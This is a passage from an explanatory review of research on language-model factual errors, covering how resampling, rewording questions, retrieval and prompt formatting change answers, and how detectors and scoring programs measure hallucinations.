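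The middle column matters most for voting. On short factual questions under one fixed prompt, at temperature 0.5, these models were right on some attempts but not others for only about one question in twenty or fewer. Voting over samples of that prompt can change the result on few other questions. Six attempts will miss some right answers that come up rarely (one with a 10% chance is absent from all six about half the time), but those would lose the vote anyway. Samples can vary more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

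The next step is to change the prompt on the known questions. In *HACK*, the changes came in four kinds:

- instructions to be truthful, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based"
- requests written in the voice of some character, such as a hesitant speaker or an old granny
- a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, with deliberate spelling mistakes
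- "realistic" prompts, such as a plain request for help with a tricky question.

The models then got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. The realistic and truthful prompts caused errors nearly as often as the Alice and Bob story. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

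The experiment doesn't show that telling a model to be accurate makes it less accurate. It includes only questions that the model had already answered correctly six times out of six, so the score could not improve. The changed prompts also had one worked example, while the knowledge test had three. None of the four settings changes only the number of examples, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the added text.

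Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the model has stored the answers to questions labeled "known". They used steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates, pushing them toward the pattern typical of right answers. The vector contains no facts about the question, so it should help only if the answer is already in the weights. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had never got right. This difference supports the labels, although steering left about four in five of the errors on known questions uncorrected. The few successes in the other group suggest that the model has stored some answers that it failed to give in all six attempts.

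### How confident the errors are

The model is uncertain when it makes some of these errors and certain when it makes others. Both papers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they choose the cutoff that best separates right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. This gives a stricter cutoff than the natural mix would, since that mix contains few errors.

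In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the cutoff, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability but 20% by semantic entropy. The semantic-entropy figure is more relevant to resampling, because the first token can be nearly certain while the rest of the answer varies.

With a changed prompt, models wrongly answered 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions they knew, and 9% to 43% of those wrong answers were given with certainty. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that a changed prompt produces a confident error on roughly 0.3% to 6% of the questions a model knows. Such errors are uncommon, but resampling the changed prompt is a poor way to find them.

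Both papers repeated the semantic entropy measurement on the Mistral models at temperature 0.5 and found that certain errors were even more common than at temperature 1, as the arithmetic of odds above predicts. Certain errors are therefore not peculiar to temperature 1. The increase doesn't show that the models became surer in a sense that matters to a user, because lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more whether or not the answer is right.

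Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in their wrong answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Some of these errors are disputable, though. That paper gives one example of a confident error from each of six models, and in two of them the reference answer seems to be the problem. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, which is the standard term in ecology, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Gemma-Instruct said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Other examples are plainly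 wrong, such as Mistral-Instruct naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found one that the exact-match test had mislabeled. Both papers also filtered out near-matches before measuring certainty, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. The phenomenon is probably real, but the percentages are less reliable than they look.

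### From one prompt to the weights

Low entropy under one prompt is good evidence that more samples of that prompt won't help, but very weak evidence of what the model would do under another prompt. In each of the confident errors above, the model gave a wrong answer with near certainty under one prompt and the expected answer six times out of six under another, with the same weights.

Which questions produce confident errors also depends on the prompt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the Alice and Bob story with those from a prompt in a child's voice. Of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one prompt, between 7% and 36% did so under both. That is well above the 2% to 13% overlap between random sets of errors of the same size, so some questions do seem prone to confident errors. Still, even at the top of the range,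 nearly two thirds of these questions produced a confident error under only one prompt. Under the other, the model either answered correctly or was wrong with less certainty.

These experiments show that some low-entropy errors depend on the prompt. They don't show how many do, because Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors among questions they already knew the model could answer. The figures in *HACK* allow a crude estimate.

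For every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B passes the six-out-of-six test on 660 and never gets 306 right. The realistic prompts make it miss 5.2% of those 660, or about 34. If the 306 all stay wrong, the model makes about 340 errors under a realistic prompt, and one in ten of them would disappear if the user went back to the plain prompt with three worked examples. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives about one in twenty.

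These numbers leave out the few questions in the middle column, and some of the 306 might come out right under the new prompt. They also cover errors of every level of certainty and only one alternative prompt. Trying many prompts would turn up more errors that at least one prompt corrects, as Kim and colleagues found when they counted 62% of errors as correctable. But that is a much weaker test than six right answers out of six, and a prompt that only occasionally produces the right answer won't make it the majority answer. Together, the two results suggest that switching to any single new prompt would correct only a minority of confident factual errors in small models.

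High entropy doesn't show that resampling will help either, since scattered errors have high entropy too.

### Detectors that use more than the samples

If the samples all agree, evidence of an error has to come from somewhere else. Tan and colleagues tried a second model. They pass the first model's answer through a "verifier" model, train a probe on the verifier's hidden states, and combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

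score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

The weight λ is chosen on held-out questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

Much of the gain may come from the verifier being a better model. In a separate test by Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825 on the model's self-consistent errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier raised the score to 0.879. Adding Qwen2.5-72B instead raised it to 0.869, and the best λ was 1, which gives no weight to the 7B model's own hidden states. A user who can run a 72B model could ask it the question directly. But size can't explain why verifiers with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little (0.836 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama). The second model seems to help partly because it makes different mistakes.

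In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used one model and changed the probe's training data instead. An ordinary probe is trained mostly on hesitant errors, so they raised the share of confident errors on known questions to 65%. They scored each method by the share of these confident errors it caught. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer did worst, sampling methods came next, and probes did best. The retrained probe beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%, which the researchers call a slight gain.

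Probes need hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide, and training questions with known answers. They also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Tan and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.79 to 0.73 on self-consistent errors when its training questions came from the other dataset. Without hidden states, the main alternative is to sample answers from a second model as well and check whether the two models agree. According to Tan and colleagues, this takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

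## Rewording the question

Sampling one prompt many times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether an error comes from that prompt or from the weights. To find out, researchers reword the question without changing its meaning. An error that persists across dozens of rewordings probably comes from the weights. If some rewordings remove the error, the wording matters, though a vote across all the rewordings may still give the wrong answer.

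### Keeping the meaning fixed

Rewording a question can easily change what it asks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo write nine rewordings of each question and then answer all ten versions. Llama correctly answered "Khartoum" when asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet. When asked at which "geographical location" the rivers meet, it answered "Sudan's confluence", which counted as wrong. But the second question no longer asks for a city, and the answer is vague rather than false. Some of the errors that rewording seems to cause are probably of this kind.

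A rewording can also help too much, by adding a hint. Kim and colleagues used generative AI to write their paraphrases, checked them for hints, and then measured how much each one changed the probability of the right answer:

ΔI = log P(right answer | paraphrase) − log P(right answer | original question)

A hint in the paraphrase would make ΔI positive. The values centred near zero, both for errors that some paraphrase corrected and for errors that none did, so hints can't explain most of the corrections. Rewording gives a model another try at the question, but on average it makes the right answer no more likely than the original wording did.

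### The re-elicitation test

Kim's group developed a fixed procedure for rewording questions, which they call a re-elicitation test. They used it to test Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

1. Ask the question as originally worded. If the answer is right, there is no error to classify.
2. Write 30 paraphrases.
3. Combine each paraphrase with three instructions that ask only for an answer, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." A second version of the test adds a fourth instruction, which invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
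4. Generate answers under five decoding settings. One is greedy. The other four pair a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the likeliest tokens that together hold 80% or 95% of the probability.
5. Label the error a semantic illusion if any attempt is right, expressed uncertainty if none is right but at least one expresses doubt, and otherwise a confabulation in this group's sense.

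The full grid has 450 combinations per question, or 600 with the fourth instruction, but most of them are unnecessary. Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa reached roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the test's mix of 62% semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty, a kappa of 0.8 means that the two sets of labels agree on about 90% of the questions.

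Decoding settings mattered less than wording. Llama produced identical text across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

The small sets came from the same pool of 30 paraphrases, so their agreement with the full pool must become perfect as they grow to 30, whatever the model does. The stability is therefore limited evidence of what 100 or 300 paraphrases would reveal.

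This matters most for the errors that no paraphrase corrected, because an untested wording might still work. If a model answers a question correctly under 2% of all possible wordings, it has an 82% chance of getting all of ten paraphrases wrong and a 55% chance with 30. Testing more wordings can only shrink the confabulation group, so the 36% is an upper bound on the errors that rewording can't correct. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduces that figure to 4%, but it doesn't make the facts any more accessible, because the model still never answers those questions correctly.

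### How often a rewording works

An error is labelled a semantic illusion if at least one of the model's attempts is right, so the label doesn't show how often rewording succeeds. Kim and colleagues report this separately in their appendix, as the share of the 30 variants that a model answers correctly. Among semantic illusions, the median share was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four wordings out of 30.

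Voting would seldom correct such an error. If all the wrong answers agree, a vote among five attempts returns the right answer 3.7% of the time at a success rate of 0.17 and 1.8% of the time at 0.13, which is worse than a single attempt. With unlimited votes, the right answer can win only if it is more common than each wrong answer, which requires at least five different wrong answers at 0.17 and at least seven at 0.13.

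By these figures, roughly 38 of every 100 wrong answers never come out right under any wording. The other 62 are semantic illusions. Half of those are at or below the median, so another 31 come out right less than about one time in six. Voting is unlikely to correct these 69. The errors it could correct are among the remaining 31, and how many it would correct depends on how often each comes out right and how the wrong answers split.

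Razavi and colleagues found a similar pattern. When their models answered the original question correctly, they usually got most of the rewordings right too, but when they missed it, most often only one of the ten versions produced a right answer.

The models couldn't predict which wordings of a question they would answer correctly. When asked whether they could answer each version of the TriviaQA questions, they were right between 47% and 52% of the time, which is about chance. Llama predicted success on almost every version. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples did better, at 66%.

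Versions closer to the original wording were also more likely to get a right answer. Razavi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original questions in training, which is plausible for public trivia. If so, paraphrases have a disadvantage in these tests that they wouldn't have with unpublished questions.

### Lucky guesses

A model that doesn't know a fact may guess it given enough tries. The re-elicitation test would then record a semantic illusion, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the fact was in the weights. This is more likely when there are fewer plausible answers. The table assumes that guesses are independent and that every plausible answer is equally likely.

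| Plausible answers | At least 1 right in 10 tries | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 4 right in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 (a birthday) | 3% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 50 (a US state) | 18% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | 35% |

A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the question has hundreds of possible answers. The full grid weakens this evidence further, because a model that made 450 independent guesses at a birthday would be right at least once 71% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, since a model tends to repeat its most likely guess at low temperatures, but the grid still gives it many more chances than the number of paraphrases suggests.

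Four right answers in 30, about the median for Llama, are much harder to get by luck. So luck probably can't explain most semantic illusions above the median, except on questions with few plausible answers, but it could explain a fair number of those below it. The check for hints doesn't rule out luck, because a model can guess correctly without a hint.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests whether a model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on how the answer options are phrased. It scores the model by the probability it gives to each option, and rewords the options. Rewording only the correct option and counting its best version raised scores by 5 to 9 points. This gave the correct option more chances than the wrong ones to get a high probability, so the study rewords all the options.

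The re-elicitation test has the same asymmetry, since it counts a question as correctable if the right answer appears even once, no matter how many wrong answers also appear. A fair control would pick a wrong answer of the same type for each question (another city, another year) and count how often it appears at least once. If the right answer appeared for 62% of questions and the wrong one for 10%, most of the right answers would reflect something the model had learned, but if the two rates were close, most would be lucky guesses.

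Lucky guesses also weaken the claim that the confabulation share is an upper bound. The bound holds for facts that no wording elicits, which is how Kim and colleagues define it. It may not hold for facts missing from the weights, because a lucky guess removes a question from the confabulation count even though the model never learned the answer.

The distinction matters less for voting, because a right answer that appears once in 30 attempts loses the vote whether it came from a guess or from a fact the model rarely recalls. Someone who can check answers can use it in either case.

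### Which errors the existing methods correct

Whatever the labels say about knowledge, they do predict which errors other methods can correct. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including seven that rely on some estimate of the model's uncertainty. The methods saw only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. These are the averages for the seven:

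| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Labels from answer-only instructions* | | | |
| Errors missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| *Labels with "I don't know" invited* | | | |
| Errors missed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The correction rates apply only to errors that a method flagged. The methods missed about a third of the semantic illusions, so they detected and corrected only roughly a fifth of them overall. For confabulations, the overall figure was under 3%. The seven methods were fairly consistent on semantic illusions, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On confabulations, the standard deviation was 7.3 points around a mean of 3.9%, which suggests that one or two methods made most of the corrections.

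The gap between 29.5% and 3.9% partly follows from how the labels are defined. A semantic illusion is a question on which the right answer sometimes appears, so almost anything that makes the model answer again will correct some of them. Asking the median semantic illusion again in different words would correct it 13% to 17% of the time. The average is probably higher, so the methods may add little beyond another attempt. But the gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrases, such as those that change how the model picks tokens, so the labels carry some information about errors beyond their response to rewording.

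Among the methods that add no information, those that read the model's hidden states did best on confabulations. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes can detect some errors that appear in every sample.

Only methods that bring in outside knowledge, for instance by retrieving documents, corrected a substantial share of confabulations. They corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, and more of the semantic illusions. The 20% rate is lower than one would expect if the model simply lacked the facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge helps only if it includes the particular fact the model is missing.

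One review of 91 papers on hallucination recommends trying other wordings before adding outside knowledge, because rewording takes fewer resources. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and 11% did so without testing whether another wording, instruction or decoding setting would remove the error.

### Same accuracy, different answers

The tests described so far start from questions that a model got wrong. Rewording can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on this case. If rewording corrects about as many answers as it spoils, a model's overall accuracy stays about the same even if many of its individual answers change.

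Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity. They measured it on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with 16 open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from families such as Pythia, OPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They define a benchmark's ambiguity as the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices. The table gives the range of ambiguity across the 16 models for the three benchmarks they discuss most.

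| Benchmark | What changes | Prompts | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording of the text | 10 | 30–53% | 0.8–1.5 points | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 | 28–40% | 0.2–1.4 points | 31–70% |
| TruthfulQA | Order of the worked examples | 50 | 20–39% | 0.7–1.3 points | 14–23% |

Only the Wiki-FACTOR row concerns rewording. In that benchmark, the model reads a short passage and picks the true continuation from several candidates. The researchers paraphrased the passage with an automatic tool but didn't check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some of the 37% to 48% may come from faulty paraphrases.

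The most quoted result is for Med-HALT, the medical test. For most of the larger models, accuracy varied by less than half a point from prompt to prompt, but the answer changed on at least half the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was an exception, changing its answer on 31% of them.

Accuracy can stay stable when the prompt changes individual answers, because gains and losses nearly cancel over many questions. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, and on half of them a model's answer depends on the prompt, with a 30% chance of being right each time. The number of right answers among those 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 14, or 0.7 points on the whole test. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that the individual answers are stable.

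Ambiguity makes answers look less stable than they are. A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt gives a different answer, so the measure rises with the number of prompts. If a model gave its usual answer 95% of the time on every question, its ambiguity would be about 40% with 10 prompts, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. The Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT figures could therefore come from answers that rarely change. Ambiguity on TruthfulQA was 14% to 23% with 50 prompts, so most answers there hardly ever change.

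Ganesh and colleagues get around this with self-consistency, the chance that two random prompts agree, which is also the measure behind their prompt-agnostic label. By this measure, most errors on TruthfulQA are repeated, as one would expect from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Errors on Med-HALT are more often random, which fits accuracies not far above guessing. Wiki-FACTOR falls in between.

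The measure also lowers the count of right answers. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models with accuracies of about 25% to 30% were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions. Some of their apparent knowledge depended on the benchmark's choice of prompt. A vote would keep a prompt-dependent right answer only when it was the most common answer.

### What detectors respond to

In the same study, Ganesh and colleagues argue that common hallucination detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. They tested four scores, including the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each score over right answers and over wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They did the same for prompt-agnostic and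 prompt-sensitive answers.

Across three benchmarks and four scores, the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant at the 5% level in eleven of twelve comparisons. The difference between right and wrong answers was significant in six of twelve, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA.

The detectors do seem to follow consistency more closely, but "not correctness" is too strong given the six out of twelve. The tests also use averages, so they provide little evidence of how well a detector would sort individual answers, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is most convincing for TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat their mistakes and a score based on uncertainty therefore has little signal to use. Similarly, semantic entropy scored close to chance when Tan and colleagues tested it on errors that every sample shared.

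### Rewording and retrieval

Adding retrieved documents to the prompt should make answers more stable, because the prompt then contains the right answer. But retrieval also depends on the wording, since the software uses the question to decide which documents to fetch. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with a common word-matching retrieval method, using Wikipedia as the source. They paraphrased the prompts of Wiki-FACTOR and of FEVER, a test in which models judge whether a claim is true.

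Retrieval increased the number of consistently right answers, but many errors that had been the same under every prompt then changed from one prompt to another. On Wiki-FACTOR, the paraphrases retrieved different documents for about 70% to 75% of the questions with unstable answers, compared with 24% to 29% of those with consistently right answers. On FEVER, they retrieved different documents for at least 80% of the questions in every category, so the link between unstable retrieval and unstable answers is much weaker there.

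In one Wiki-FACTOR example, a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1989. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly chose the continuation that put his retirement in 1992, and two random paraphrases led to the same answer 82% of the time. With retrieval, some paraphrases fetched a document with the right year, and the model corrected itself only on those, so agreement between paraphrases fell to 45%.

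The researchers present this as a new source of inconsistency, but it can help someone who plans to take a majority vote across paraphrases, because voting can correct an error only if some paraphrases avoid it. The inconsistency can also spoil a good answer. In another example, the model mostly gave the right answer without retrieval, but its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49 when some paraphrases fetched unrelated documents.

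### Agreement that makes a model worse

A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase may still be wrong. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) write several paraphrases of a prompt, take the greedy answer to each, and compute the share of paraphrases that lead to the most common answer. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so any disagreement comes from the wording. They call only this disagreement "hallucination" and treat stable wrong answers as a separate problem, whereas Kim's group counts both as hallucinations.

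The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. On average, 23.8% of its answers matched the most common one. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model, the figure rose to 55.9%. But in a test with ten paraphrases of 50 prompts per subject, agreement rose only from 0.296 to 0.316 on arithmetic word problems and fell from 0.440 to 0.232 on factual questions.

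One of their examples shows why agreement across paraphrases is a bad target on its own. Asked for the largest planet, the original model answered Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, depending on the wording. The compressed model answered the sun for six of ten paraphrases. Compression turned an intermittent error into a repeated one, so a vote would now return the sun.

This is weak evidence for any general claim. The model is far smaller than those people normally use, and the researchers work for a company with a patent pending on the compression method. Some of the disagreement may also be superficial, since Flouro and Chadwick say the original model answered the word problems in varying formats.

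### Larger models

Both main studies relied on models that were small or old when the papers appeared. Kim and colleagues based their main results on two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and used slightly larger ones, such as Gemma 3 27B, only to check that the labels stabilize at about ten paraphrases. Ganesh and colleagues used models from 2021 to 2024.

Tests on the models closest to the frontier also found little change in averages when questions were reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased roughly 400 TruthfulQA questions for each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, and gave each question the label that most of its paraphrases received. Compared with the original wording, the share of questions with any given label moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. As in the Med-HALT example, a stable total can hide changes in individual answers.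 The older models also changed their answers least on TruthfulQA, so it is less likely than most tests to show an effect from rewording.

*RoParQ* (2025) tests a wider range of models, including Llama-3.1-405B, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its consistency score takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrases of each question, averages it over the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm, so one extra point means half the average standard deviation. A question the model gets wrong all three times has a standard deviation of zero, just like one it gets right all three times. A high score can therefore mean that a model has learned the answers or that it repeats its errors, and its accuracy is needed to distinguish the two.

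The results for small models may not carry over to larger ones. Tan and colleagues found that errors which vary between samples become rarer as models grow, while errors that every sample repeats do not. If rewording follows the same trend, a larger model would make fewer errors that a new wording could correct, and the 62% that Kim's group measured would be too high for it. But a larger model has also learned more facts that it might recall under one wording but not another, which would raise the share.

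## Changing the format of the prompt

Even a careful paraphrase may slightly change what a question means. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the words and changing only the format, such as the separator after a label, the spacing, the capitalization, the order of the options, or whether the prompt is in plain text, Markdown or JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data). These changes should not affect the answer, but they also influence the layout of the reply, and the program that scores the reply may then miss a right answer. An apparent effect of format can therefore come from the model or from the scoring.

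### Sampling formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt. If a prompt has the fields "Passage:" and "Answer:", the grammar can replace the colons, add spaces, put the labels in capitals or change the separator between fields. It can also renumber options, for example from A, B, C to I, II, III.

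They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and drew ten formats at random for each, keeping the instruction and worked examples the same. For each model they computed the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

The best-known result is a 76-point spread in accuracy across formats for Llama 2 13B, but the median spread across ten formats was 7.5 points. If accuracy roughly follows a bell curve across formats, the range of ten samples is about three standard deviations, so a 7.5-point spread implies a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. A format picked at random for such a task would usually score within a few points of the average. On a fifth of the tasks, however, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. Ten formats also understate the full range, and Sclar and colleagues estimate that testing twenty would increase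 the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

No format was reliably good. A format that beat another on Llama 2 7B also beat it on Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, similarly varied the wording of instructions, using about 5,000 paraphrases, 39 tasks and 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. For tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they required replies to match the expected string exactly, so a correct answer in an unexpected form scored zero.

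### Right answers that a program can't read

An answer that a scoring program can't read gets the same score as a wrong answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example of each. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a wheeze and a barrel chest and asks for the diagnosis in JSON, under the key "answer". When the vocabulary was changed, the model still correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but put it under "My answer is", where a program looking for "answer" would not find it. When the sentence order was changed, the model incorrectly diagnosed pulmonary edema. Rewording caused both failures here, but changing the layout can cause them too.

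Suppose a user asks a model when the bridge opened, twenty times with each of two wrappers (templates that surround the question). One wrapper asks for only the year, and the other asks for a JSON object with the single key "answer". With the JSON wrapper, the model often puts the object in a Markdown code fence, and the scoring program rejects those replies.

| | Plain wrapper | JSON wrapper |
|---|---|---|
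| Replies that give 1931 (right) | 14 | 11 |
| Replies that give 1913 (wrong) | 6 | 9 |
| Replies the program rejects | 0 | 12 (7 with 1931, 5 with 1913) |
| Score out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Vote among accepted replies | 1931 wins, 14 to 6 | Tie, 4 to 4 |

The score falls by ten, but the model gives the right year only three fewer times. In the other seven cases, the answer was right but the program rejected it because of the code fence. Stripping the fence before reading the reply recovers those seven, and 1931 then wins the JSON vote by 11 to 9. Only a different prompt could recover the other three.

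### How much of the spread comes from scoring

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often replies were readable and how often they were right. The study ran four models on seven question-answering tasks with five prompt wrappers. Each combination used 200 questions with five samples per question, for a total of 140,000 replies. The wrappers asked for a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. The table gives the gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the tasks.

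| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share of readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The JSON wrapper forbade Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies to it started with a code fence. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies and marked 0.7% correct. A code fence doesn't make the answer inside it wrong, so most of the drop in accuracy probably happened because the program couldn't read the replies.

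Mehta also fitted a regression, in which accuracy rose by about 0.82 points for each extra point of readable replies, after controlling for model, task and wrapper. This is weaker evidence than it looks because an unreadable reply always scores zero, so accuracy has to rise with readability if the model gets most readable replies right. The regression doesn't show what the unreadable replies contained.

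The study also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, so a model that followed the instruction to reason first would often run out before it reached the answer. Some of the apparent sensitivity to format may come from this limit.

When Mehta sampled each question five times with the same wrapper and took a majority vote, accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points. If 2.8% of replies are readable and the failures are independent, 87% of questions get no readable reply in five tries. So a formatting failure can look like a repeated error under one wrapper and disappear under another.

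Some benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options and take the highest, instead of reading a reply. This method always yields an answer. Sclar and colleagues used it for their main results, so unreadable replies can't explain the 76-point spread. When they instead required the generated text to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model.

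The better format can differ between the two methods. In one task, the model sorts passages into four types of stereotype. Under ranking, adding colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" cut accuracy from 82.6% to 4.3%. Under the text-matching method, the colons raised it from 33.2% to 61.2%.

Ranking can also mislead, because the option with the highest probability may not be the one the model would give in a written reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, checked this with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates that varied both wording and layout. They had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranking put Gemma 2 9B anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. According to the judge,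 the same model averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with that standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

The 76-point spread may be partly the same artefact. But Sclar and colleagues mostly tested models without instruction tuning and showed them worked examples that ended in just a label, so ranking is a fairer measure of what those models would write.

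Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that changing only the character between worked examples had large effects in newer models. They tried 30 characters, including the newline, the comma and the hash sign. These are the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Average | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread |
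|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 65% | 42% | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 60% | 31% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 79% | 33% | 46 |

One separator, the question mark, accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's variance. Without it, the standard deviation would drop from 8.8 points to under 6.

The averages are also suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in this study but scored about 83% with the judge used by Hua and colleagues. The two studies set up their prompts differently, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But the model can evidently answer many questions that it didn't get credit for at 44%. Su and colleagues say that they didn't design their set-up to maximize any model's score. They placed the worked examples directly in the user's message, as an ordinary user might.

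Adding one line to the prompt to name the separator recovered much of the loss. Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and the 70B model's rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Perhaps the models had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began.

### Formats that change the answer

Better scoring removes most of the variation in averages, but individual answers still change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Even with greedy decoding, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions. This share was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 32% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 12% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

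Hua and colleagues found that templates hardly affect the average score, but templates do affect the answers to individual questions, and voting is done question by question. The 27% figure also includes questions on which only one template in twelve gave a different result, which would usually not change the outcome of a vote.

The templates varied both layout and wording, so the graded answers don't separate their effects. Reordering the answer options isolates layout better, and it changed many of the Med-HALT answers that Ganesh's group collected. The only figure for a stronger model is second-hand, from a study cited by Alkaeed in which GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the order of the choices changed. That average doesn't show how many answers changed.

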